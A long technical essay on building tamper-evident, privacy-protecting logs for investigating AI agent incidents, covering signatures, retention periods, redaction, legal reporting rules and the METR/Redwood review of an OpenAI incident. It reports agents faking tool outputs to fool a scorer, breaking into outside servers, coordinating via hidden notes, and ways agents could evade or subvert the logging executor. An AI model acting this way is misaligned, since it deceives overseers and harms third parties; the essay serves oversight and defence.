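Digital signatures take more computation than MACs but need not slow a lab down. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, signing took 83% of the time for each event and limited the system to 1,750 events a second. But one signature on a root covers every record beneath it. If 1,000 machines each send a batch every five seconds and the lab signs one root per batch, it needs 200 signatures a second, and a single processor core could produce 2,100 a second in 2009.

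### When a public ledger adds anything

A public ledger, or blockchain, is a record kept by many independent computers so that no single organisation can rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that publishing 1,000 roots, enough for 100,000 actions, would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At those prices, a lab that published one root a minute for all its records would pay about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network or $9,900 a day on Ethereum. Fees vary a lot, but they are unlikely to be an obstacle on the cheaper network.

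According to the paper, locked storage and a hash chain are enough for internal audits, and organisations that already know each other may do better with an agreed log or timestamping service. The paper reserves the ledger for disputes between parties that never agreed on anyone neutral. AI labs could easily face such disputes, because a company whose server an agent breaks into probably had no arrangement with the lab beforehand.

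But such a company could also accept signatures from several reputable witnesses that it had no part in choosing. The paper found that only the version with the ledger allowed neutral verification, but none of the versions it tested used a witness. The results therefore show that some outside record is necessary, but not that it has to be a blockchain.

A ledger stores the roots a lab sends but, unlike a witness, doesn't check that the log behind them is consistent. A lab could publish two series of roots from two accounts and later direct investigators to the more convenient one. To rule this out, the lab has to announce beforehand which account is the real one, which is a kind of prior agreement. The ledger also holds only roots, so investigators still depend on the lab or someone else for the records and proofs.

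Most labs would do better with several independent witnesses than with a ledger. A ledger could serve as an inexpensive backup in case the witnesses shut down or lose their copies.

### Having the executor sign

All of these methods start with whatever record the software produces. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey warned that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Such logs would not have exposed the faked tool outputs in OpenAI's transcripts, and they can't reveal an action that no program recorded.

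It therefore matters which program signs a record. Sharif's format allows an optional signature with the agent's own private key. This links the record to a particular agent, but an agent that can access the key can also sign a false record. A stronger proposal is for the executor to sign every tool-call record, outside the model's reach and with a key that the agent never holds. The executor should already write one record before each tool call and another afterwards, so it would only have to sign both. The opening record would also contain the digest of the previous record. The closing record would contain the digest of the result, and the executor would sign it before passing the result to the harness.

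Investigators can later compute the digest of each result in the transcript and compare it with the signed one. If the two digests differ, something changed the result after it left the executor. Resetting an agent's container would not erase the executor's records, because the executor keeps them elsewhere. With forward-secure keys, someone who broke into the executor could not forge its earlier records.

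The executor's signature can confirm only what the executor received. If an agent has replaced the program that lists files in its container, the executor will sign the replacement's false list. Checking the list requires a record from another system, such as the storage server.

An agent that takes over the executor's machine can make it sign anything from then on. Keeping the signing key in a hardware device stops the agent from copying it but not from using it. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, as future work, using remote attestation to show that the program handling tool calls is an approved version. That would make the program harder to bypass or replace unnoticed, though an agent could still exploit a flaw in it.

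The lab also controls the executor and could make it sign a false record. Witnesses can't prevent this, but once they have signed a root, the lab can no longer change the records under it. A lab that wanted to deceive investigators would therefore have to falsify the record before it knew what they would ask.

The executor still cannot record actions that bypass it, such as those of a program that an agent left running in the background. Certificate Transparency addresses a similar problem. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers and other clients eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. A lab could have its storage server refuse any deletion that arrives without a signed opening record from the executor. The background program could not then delete `runs_old` by sending a request directly to the server. It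 could still do harm through a service that doesn't check for signatures, or by exploiting a flaw in one that does.

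## Keeping logs without creating a store worth stealing

A log complete enough to reconstruct an incident is also one of the most sensitive things a lab owns. Append-only storage and hash chains stop people from altering the log unnoticed, but they don't stop anyone from reading it. How much a thief or a court can obtain depends mainly on what the lab records and how long it keeps those records.

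### What accumulates

At a lab with a popular product, much of the logged data is customers' conversations, which include things people would tell almost nobody else. Internal transcripts record the staff's activity as well as the models', including what each researcher asked for and when, and which ideas failed.

Logs of tool results capture passwords and keys that nobody meant to record. If the disk-clearing agent prints a settings file to find a path, any password in that file ends up in the executor's record, the harness's transcript and the model server's copy of the next input. Evidence collected after an incident can also contain credentials. OpenAI's agents posted some on their message board in July, so the copy OpenAI made for investigators probably included them. Agents can also use leaked credentials. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents used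 credentials that other organisations had left publicly exposed.

Some transcripts contain dangerous technical material, especially those of people paid to elicit it. Anthropic searched its contractors' 133 million exchanges and ended up with a list of 1,197 high-risk transcripts. Someone seeking help with a weapon would find that list more useful than the rest of the archive, because it identifies the transcripts most likely to contain such help. Classifier verdicts therefore need as much protection as the text they describe.

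Rival developers would be more interested in research. A transcript of an agent running experiments can reveal an unpublished method and the attempts that failed. The model's reasoning is also valuable because a rival could train a model on it. OpenAI withholds the full reasoning text from the Codex harness, but a transcript fit for an investigation has to include it.

### DeepSeek's open database

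In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined what DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had exposed to the internet. Most of the roughly 30 subdomains they found looked harmless, but within minutes they also found a database that was reachable on two of the company's hosts, through ports that websites don't normally use. It ran ClickHouse, software that companies often use to store logs. The database required no password, so anyone could query it from a web page.

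One table, `log_stream`, had more than a million entries. One column held users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Visitors had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might have been able to read other files on the server. The researchers listed the tables but tried nothing more intrusive. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, and Fortune (2025) covered the exposure on 31 January.

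The oldest entries dated from 6 January, so the table covered less than a month. A 30-day retention period, which many people would consider short, would not have removed any entries. Storing the keys and the chats separately, or encrypting them, would have helped much more.

Full control also meant that a visitor could have changed or deleted entries, so DeepSeek could not have relied on those logs to investigate an incident that month. Wiz does not report whether anyone else gained access before it did. DeepSeek could have found out from a record of every query, provided it kept that record on another system.

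Monitoring suppliers create a similar risk. OpenTelemetry leaves out tool arguments and results by default, and a lab that turns them on for its investigations may be sending them to the supplier that hosts its monitoring. The supplier then holds a second copy of the sensitive text, which its administrators could misuse or expose by mistake. A lab can avoid this by sending the supplier only times, tool names and error types, and keeping the full text itself.

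### The ChatGPT logs in court

A court can order a lab to hand over its logs, so storing them carries a risk even if nobody breaks in. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, the publishers first asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting conversations. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge, refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users wanted those chats deleted and that privacy laws in many places gave them that right. By May, it had not said whether it would keep any of them. Wang's *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted",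 even where a user or a privacy law required deletion.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans. It also did not affect customers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI never stores their inputs and outputs.

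OpenAI's general duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. Under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to preserve new logs from accounts linked to a list of news websites. It also had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI describes the stored data as dating from April, although the preservation order came in mid-May. This is probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so chats deleted in late April still existed then.

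The publishers also wanted to read conversations. They asked for 1.4 billion in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and later for 120 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) reports that OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise, and argued that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case. If that figure is right, only about 2,000 of the 20 million conversations the publishers were to receive had anything to do with the case.

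OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards Wang had relied on: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a standing court order restricting what the parties could do with the evidence. OpenAI doubted that removing identifying details was enough, and its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) cites a well-known article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on how often anonymisation fails.

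Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phones are tapped, partly because OpenAI kept the conversations in the normal course of business. This matters for any lab that plans to log more, because routine storage makes a record credible as evidence, but in this case it also made the conversations harder to withhold.

In March 2026, Wang agreed with the publishers on how to remove identifying details and ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million (order quoted in the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026), so courts can compel staff records as well as product logs. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and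 destroying evidence. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The court had still not ruled on the copyright question in November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

Anthropic faced a similar demand in a separate lawsuit and agreed to produce five million conversations. OpenAI complains that both Wang and the Times used that agreement against it.

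News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' filing, is one side's argument, but it describes several problems that would also trouble an incident investigator. By June 2023, OpenAI had made the set of 78 million conversations for work on a filter against copying. After resisting handing over the set for months, OpenAI told the publishers in May 2026 that the set had been on a machine open to their inspection for more than a year. OpenAI either did not know where this copy was or knew and did not say so. A deletion schedule that covers only the original logs will miss copies like this one. OpenAI also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. Such documentation gets harder to write as the engineers who designed the logs leave.

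### How long to keep records

OpenAI's published periods, as of October 2025, depend on the product:

| Product | How long OpenAI keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat or account, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Team | Each user decides. Deleted or unsaved chats go within 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide. Deleted chats go within 30 days |
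| API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| API with zero retention | Never logged |

All but the last have an exception for legal duties. The list is about customers and gives no period for OpenAI's evaluations, training runs or internal agents, where the worst incidents of 2026 took place.

A 30-day limit on keeping those internal records would have deleted the records of how both labs' incidents began. OpenAI's agents wrote their first stray file on 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluation. Anthropic found its January incident in August, between 182 and 242 days later.

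| Retention period | OpenAI's records on 19 July | Anthropic's records in August |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Nothing before 19 June. The stray file and the first messages are gone | January incident lost |
| 90 days | The stray file's record expires that day | January incident lost |
| 180 days | Complete | January incident lost, perhaps by only a few days |
| One year | Complete | Complete |

Faster detection might not have saved the early records. If responders had understood the first alert on 27 June and stopped all deletion that day, a 30-day retention limit would still have erased everything before 28 May, including the first message on the board and the activity an internal team had noticed around 26 May.

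The argument for short retention periods is strongest for customer conversations. If traffic is steady, a thief would get about 24 times as much from a store that holds two years of conversations as from one that holds 30 days. Customers have also been told that deleted chats will disappear, and most customers will never be involved in an incident. The OpenAI case is good evidence for this argument, because the order could reach all API conversations except those of zero-retention customers.

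Zero retention leaves the lab with no transcripts to review after an incident. If a customer's agent broke into another company, investigators would have to rely on the transcript from the customer's own harness, if it kept one, even though the customer would have the most to hide. A lab could reasonably offer zero retention only to customers who keep their own records, or at least require those whose agents have internet access to keep transcripts for a year.

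Internal runs raise fewer privacy concerns. Most contain no customer data, the staff can be told about the logging when they are hired, and the models involved are often more capable and less restricted than the public ones. Since an incident can take up to 18 months to discover, and investigators then need time to work, these periods would be sensible defaults:

| Records | Full text | Metadata |
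|---|---|---|
| Evaluations, training and internal agents | Two years | Five years |
| Contractor platforms | Two years | Five years |
| Customers' deleted chats and API logs | 30 days | One year |
| Zero-retention customers | None | Whatever the contract allows |

Contractor traffic belongs with internal runs because Anthropic needed almost a year of it to find out what had gotten through while its classifiers were missing. Labs should also keep internal and customer records in separate stores with separate keys, so that a thief who gets into one doesn't get both, and a court order covering one is less likely to affect the other.

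The separation is never perfect. A researcher may paste a customer's conversation into an internal session to reproduce a bug, and the copy is then kept almost two years longer than the original. If the harness instead inserts a reference to the conversation in the customer store, the text disappears from both the internal transcript and the store when the customer deletes it.

### Separating metadata from content

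Metadata here means the facts about a session other than its text: the session number, the times, the load number of the model, the tools it called, the accounts it used, the addresses it contacted and how many bytes it sent. Responders can do much of the first hour of an investigation without opening a transcript. For example, they can list the sessions that ran on a suspect model or find the container that contacted a victim's server. DeepSeek's table did not separate metadata from text, so one query could return everything.

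Investigators can use metadata to answer only the questions that somebody anticipated when designing the fields. If the harness had set a field whenever a public address appeared in a transcript, Anthropic's staff could have run the first stage of their search through 481 million transcripts on the metadata alone. But nobody would have created a field in advance for agents leaving each other notes on a package server.

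Metadata can also be sensitive. A file name can reveal a project, and the times of an employee's sessions show when they were at work. Even a count can be sensitive, since an intruder who saw a sudden rise in flagged sessions would know that the lab had noticed something.

### Removing secrets before storage

Investigators almost never need passwords or keys, so these are the easiest content to leave out of the logs. The lab has to remove them before the collector writes to its buffer, because a compliance-mode lock would keep them in the store until the lock expires.

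Redaction software usually finds secrets by their format, since many services issue keys with a recognisable prefix. It is worse at finding ordinary passwords, which look like any other word, and keys that an agent has encoded or split across two lines. Redaction works better if every session gets its credentials from one central service, because that service can give the software the exact values to look for. Short-lived credentials also help, because a token that expires in an hour is useless to someone who steals the log a week later.

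Every component that writes records has to apply the same redaction rules. If the executor removes a password from a logged tool result but the model server stores the next input unredacted, the password is still in the logs.

Excessive redaction can ruin a log. When OpenAI first produced the 20 million conversations in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, or almost a thousand per conversation. News Plaintiffs quote Wang telling OpenAI that the data was "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions five weeks later, but the publishers complained that it still hid their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. Incident logs have a similar problem, since a rule that removes every long, random-looking string will remove most keys, but also file digests and session identifiers.

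Redaction can also remove information that investigators need to connect records. If software had replaced the Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files with the word "removed", OpenAI's responders could not have compared them with Hugging Face's records. Redaction makes replay less reliable too, because the model originally processed the real credentials. Investigators can insert invented ones of the same length, but they can't be sure the model would have treated them the same way.

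### Why a plain digest does not hide a short secret

Replacing a secret with its digest works when the secret is a long random key. The digest can't be reversed, and two records of the same key still match. This method doesn't protect a value that someone can guess.

Suppose a website sends an agent a six-digit login code, and the log stores the digest of the code instead of the code. There are only 10⁶ possible codes, from 000000 to 999999. A thief computes the digest of each one and looks for the digest in the log:

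| Value | Possibilities | Time to try all, at 10 million a second |
|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 10⁶ | 0.1 seconds |
| Ten-digit phone number | 10¹⁰ | 17 minutes |
| Random 128-bit key | About 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²⁴ years |

The thief can compute the digests of all million six-digit codes once, store them in 32 MB, and use that list to look up every such code in the log. Adding a different random value to each code before computing its digest would make the list useless, but if the random values are stored beside the digests, the thief can still find each code in a tenth of a second. Names, email addresses and short commands have the same weakness, since a thief can try a list of likely ones.

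The remedy is to store a message authentication code, computed with a secret key K:

tag = MAC(K, value)

A thief without K can't test guesses. The redaction software needs K to compute tags, so the lab should run that software as a separate service that agents and research staff can't control. When another company reports a stolen credential, staff can submit it to the service and search the log for the resulting tag. The same value always gives the same tag, so investigators can follow one credential through many sessions. A thief with the log can do this too, but can't learn the credential itself. Changing K every month stops the thief from linking tags across months, but investigators then have to compute a separate tag for each month.

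### Deleting content without breaking the chain

A lab will eventually need to delete something from a log that it has promised not to change. A customer may exercise a legal right to deletion, or the redaction software may have missed a password. Removing the record would break the hash chain, and an investigator could not easily tell the gap from tampering.

Encryption offers a way out. The lab encrypts each record rᵢ with its own key kᵢ and builds the chain from the encrypted text cᵢ:

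cᵢ = Encrypt(kᵢ, rᵢ), then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

To delete a record, the lab destroys its key. Suppose that the disk-clearing agent had printed a settings file containing a colleague's password, and that the lab later destroyed the key to that record. The values below are invented:

| i | Record | Encrypted text | Chain digest | After the lab destroys k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List directories by size | 83f1 | 6b20 | Readable |
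| 2 | Print settings file, with password | c05e | f914 | Unreadable |
| 3 | Delete `runs_old` | 17aa | 02d7 | Readable |

Deleting k₂ leaves the encrypted text of record 2 as c05e, so a checker can recompute the chain without the key and still get 6b20, f914 and 02d7. Investigators can see that a second record existed and where it came in the order, but nobody can read it. This also works in locked storage, because only the key has to be deletable.

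The method fails if the chain or the metadata also includes a plain digest of the original text, because anyone could then guess the password and check the guess against the digest, even after the key was gone. A digest of the key is safe to include because the key is long and random. Including it in the chain also commits the lab to one key, and so to one record. Without it, a dishonest lab using some common encryption methods could prepare one encrypted text that opens as two different records under two keys.

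For customer data, one key per customer is simpler than one per record, because a deletion request usually covers a whole account. At 32 bytes each, keys for a billion customers would take up 32 GB. For internal runs, one key per session is usually enough, with an extra key for any tool result that looks sensitive.

Separate keys conflict with storing each piece of text only once. If the lab encrypts the same system prompt under different keys for two sessions, the encrypted texts differ and it has to store both. It can keep most of the storage saving by encrypting shared material, such as system prompts and tool descriptions, under a common key and using individual keys only for what users wrote and tools returned. The lab should file the individually encrypted pieces under message authentication codes instead of plain digests, for the same reason that applies to login codes.

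Deletion is complete only when every copy of the key is gone, including those in backups. The lab needs key backups because losing the keys by accident would make the log unreadable. If it keeps each backup for 30 days, a deleted record becomes permanently unreadable 30 days after the request.

The main worry for an investigator is that the chain still verifies after a key is destroyed. An employee could hide the deletion of `runs_old` by destroying k₃, without touching the log. Destroying a key therefore needs the approval of two people, and a new log entry should name them and the record and give the reason. A missing key with no such entry would be grounds for suspicion.

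### Who can read the log

Encryption protects a log only if the people who hold the data do not also hold the keys. The simplest arrangement is to give the encrypted records to one team and the keys to another, so that a dishonest administrator on either team can't read the records alone. The machines that produce records can encrypt them with a public key, which can't decrypt them, so an intruder on such a machine can't read the earlier records in its buffer.

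For the most sensitive records, a lab can split the encryption key, K, between two people. It picks a random value A, computes B = K ⊕ A, and gives A to one person and B to the other. Neither half reveals anything about K on its own, but combining them recovers it. If either person loses their half, no one can decrypt the records. To avoid this, the lab can instead use a method that produces three shares, any two of which are enough to recover K.

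All of this slows an investigation. Under OpenAI's August response plan, staff have 30 minutes after an alert to establish whether it is false, which they can't do if the second keyholder is asleep. A lab needs keyholders on call. It also needs a way for one responder to open recent internal transcripts in an emergency, with an immediate alert to other staff and a review the next day. Access to customers' conversations can wait for a second approval in nearly all cases.

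The store should also log every read on a separate system, recording who read which sessions, why, and who approved it. An investigator might open 50 transcripts in a day, so if an account opens 10,000, the store should block it until someone has checked whether it is running an approved search or stealing data. The read log needs its own protection, because an employee under investigation could learn from it that colleagues had been reading their sessions.

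Approving access to each transcript separately is impractical for large searches. Anthropic's would have needed 481 million approvals. It is better to approve the search itself. Staff submit a query, a second person reviews it, and a sealed machine decrypts the transcripts, runs the query and releases only the matching session numbers. The seal matters even more when an AI model does the searching, because transcripts can contain planted instructions like those in the EchoLeak email. A model with internet access could follow them and send out what it has read.

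The METR and Redwood investigators worked in roughly this way at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, according to *The agents used better integrity primitives*, a commentary on the investigators' report. OpenAI did redact some of what they published, but Greenblatt states that these redactions were not important to their conclusions, except in the places the report points out. Letting investigators read everything and then reviewing what they take out of the building hinders them much less than redacting the transcripts beforehand.

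Such arrangements can still frustrate investigators. In the copyright case, OpenAI had the publishers' experts inspect its training data in a controlled environment in San Francisco. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI said that the publishers had requested a change to the setup, that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the publishers only had to rerun their searches. Whoever was right, investigators in a controlled environment need somewhere to save their work that the lab's routine maintenance won't erase.

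### Holds that work in time

Short retention periods are acceptable only if the lab can suspend them quickly. As soon as staff suspect an incident, they should place a hold on all records from the affected environment, not just those from sessions that already look suspicious.

In the July investigation, OpenAI provided the larger set of transcripts, dated 7 to 13 July, on 15 and 16 August, according to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026). If the retention period had been 30 days and the hold had covered only the original 285 transcripts, the last of the others would have expired on 12 August, three days before OpenAI began providing them.

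A hold also has to stop the program that deletes logs. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations while Wang's order was in force, and so had to replace more than a million of the 20 million in the agreed sample. They also complain that it had compressed tens of billions of logs, so that they still existed but could not be searched. OpenAI denies obstruction. An incident team should decide beforehand which systems a hold must cover, including compression jobs and copies at suppliers, and should keep at least the most recent months of logs searchable.

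Holds also need to end. In October 2025, OpenAI was still storing chats from April to September that users had deleted. It kept them in separate, secured storage that only a small, audited team could access. This is a reasonable way to keep data that nobody may use, but the data could leak for as long as it is kept. A named person should review every hold, perhaps every three months, and either renew it in writing or let the normal deletion schedule resume.

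A lab can test its hold mechanism before an incident requires it. Staff create a record with a one-day retention period, place a hold on it, and check on the third day that the store still has it. They then release the hold and check that the record disappears from both the store and the backups.

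## Showing outsiders what the lab did

A lab could give a company 50 transcripts of an agent attacking the company's servers, with digests to prove that nobody had edited them, and still mislead the company by leaving out a 51st. A reader who doesn't trust the lab needs to know how it chose the records, what it removed from them, and who held them and could have changed them. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't analyse incidents or hold developers accountable if developers keep the reports internal, and that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find.

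### What the law requires

The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and for general-purpose models. Systems used in hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement can count as high-risk. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use. The article lists what to record only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

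These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Even without the delay, the rules would probably not have covered the July incidents, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and a lab's internal cybersecurity test is not normally a listed purpose.

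The 2026 paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. For example, a log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not whether anyone had told the recruiter to check it.

The EU AI Act's *Recital 115* calls on developers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks to keep track of any serious incident and report it without undue delay. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

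The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) specifies what developers report and when. A developer's first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the "chain of events" and the available evidence. The developer has two days to submit it after learning that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates follow at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, has to include a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs used and any safeguards that failed.

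The Code does not require developers to log every session, but they would struggle to describe the chain of events without logs. They must keep the information they gather for at least five years, which doesn't help if a transcript expired before anyone gathered it. Ezell and colleagues criticised an earlier draft for not explaining how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final version specifies some of the information but leaves the method to the developer.

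Three US states have passed laws on large AI developers. California's SB 53 gives these developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The report must include the nature and date of the incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If there is an imminent public threat, the limit is 24 hours, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*.

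New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend it later. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request, so outsiders other than the state can't use them to check the lab's account.

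Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, and it goes further than the other two by making large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They cover compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, the document that sets out how a developer manages catastrophic risks. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

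| Law | Applies from | Main requirement | What a lab without good records could not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Logs, kept for at least six months | The logs themselves |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Incident reports | The chain of events and the root cause |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days | A reliable date and description |
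| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | The facts that make an incident reportable, and when staff learned them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Incident reports and annual audits | Evidence that it followed its own framework |

A lab can make its logging enforceable by promising it in its framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer's framework must describe how it responds to incidents and manages risks from internal use. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A lab that promised to record every internal session and keep the transcript for two years could be penalized for failing to do so, which also gives a cautious lab a reason to promise less.

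### Deadlines that start with discovery

The EU, California and New York deadlines run from when the lab finds out, so a lab with poor monitoring gets a later deadline than one with good monitoring. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them to the break-in until 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day. If all three sets of rules had applied, its first reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. OpenAI could have met every deadline despite taking nine days to discover its agents' role.

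New York's wording leaves less room for this. Its 72-hour period can also start when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, an internal team and some responders knew about the message board weeks before the break-in. In a similar case, a regulator could ask whether a company counts as knowing what a few of its staff know. To answer, the company would need dated records of who read each alert and what they concluded.

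In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The June and September dates alone don't show how much of the delay was due to slow detection rather than slow disclosure. A legal deadline for disclosure could have informed the government months earlier if OpenAI knew in June, but would have made little difference if OpenAI found out only in September.

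The following month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic took two months to find and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The session's tool-call records should have included the submission, but someone would have had to search them to find it. A daily list of every form agents sent to public websites would probably have revealed the tip within a day.

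Neither case clearly meets New York's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition mostly requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did fake tool outputs in July, but they did so to fool an automated scorer, so it is debatable whether that incident qualifies. Under the European Commission's broader Code, a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

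### The terms of METR's access

None of these reporting duties gives an outside researcher the right to enter a lab. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI set many of the terms. Greenblatt describes these terms in unusual detail, so readers can judge how much to rely on the findings.

The parties reached an agreement on 29 July. The investigators were to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading.

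OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The investigators could not independently check the first claim. The period left out the first message board in May and the days after 13 July, when agents took control of more of OpenAI's own systems.

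The agreement also limited the investigation to seven questions. Six concerned the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The question was fair because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, but the answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI. The investigators were not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI had handled its own investigation.

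They also had no access to the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also gave feedback that led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

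OpenAI and the investigators agreed on wording to describe the redactions where they could, to limit their effect. The report also opens with a statement about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description. The investigators could have changed this statement to warn readers if OpenAI had cut a major finding and refused to let them mention the cut. Readers still depend on the investigators' judgement of what is important.

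### Was it independent?

Critics objected that the investigation was too small and too narrow, and that nobody in another industry would call it independent. They pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the period and the questions, had withheld the main model, and could redact the result. OpenAI had also provided the computing credits, and the investigators analysed the transcripts with a model that had taken part in the attack. METR's access to the next incident would depend on OpenAI's goodwill, which could discourage METR from being too critical. Some critics blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. They argued that the law should require companies to accept such investigations after a sufficiently serious incident.

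METR answered part of this in its report. It took no payment apart from the credits, and did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. It received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and OpenAI twice provided more data after the investigators questioned the data they had. Greenblatt and the others explain that METR depends on good working relationships with developers, and that a hostile report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They acknowledge that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive conclusions.

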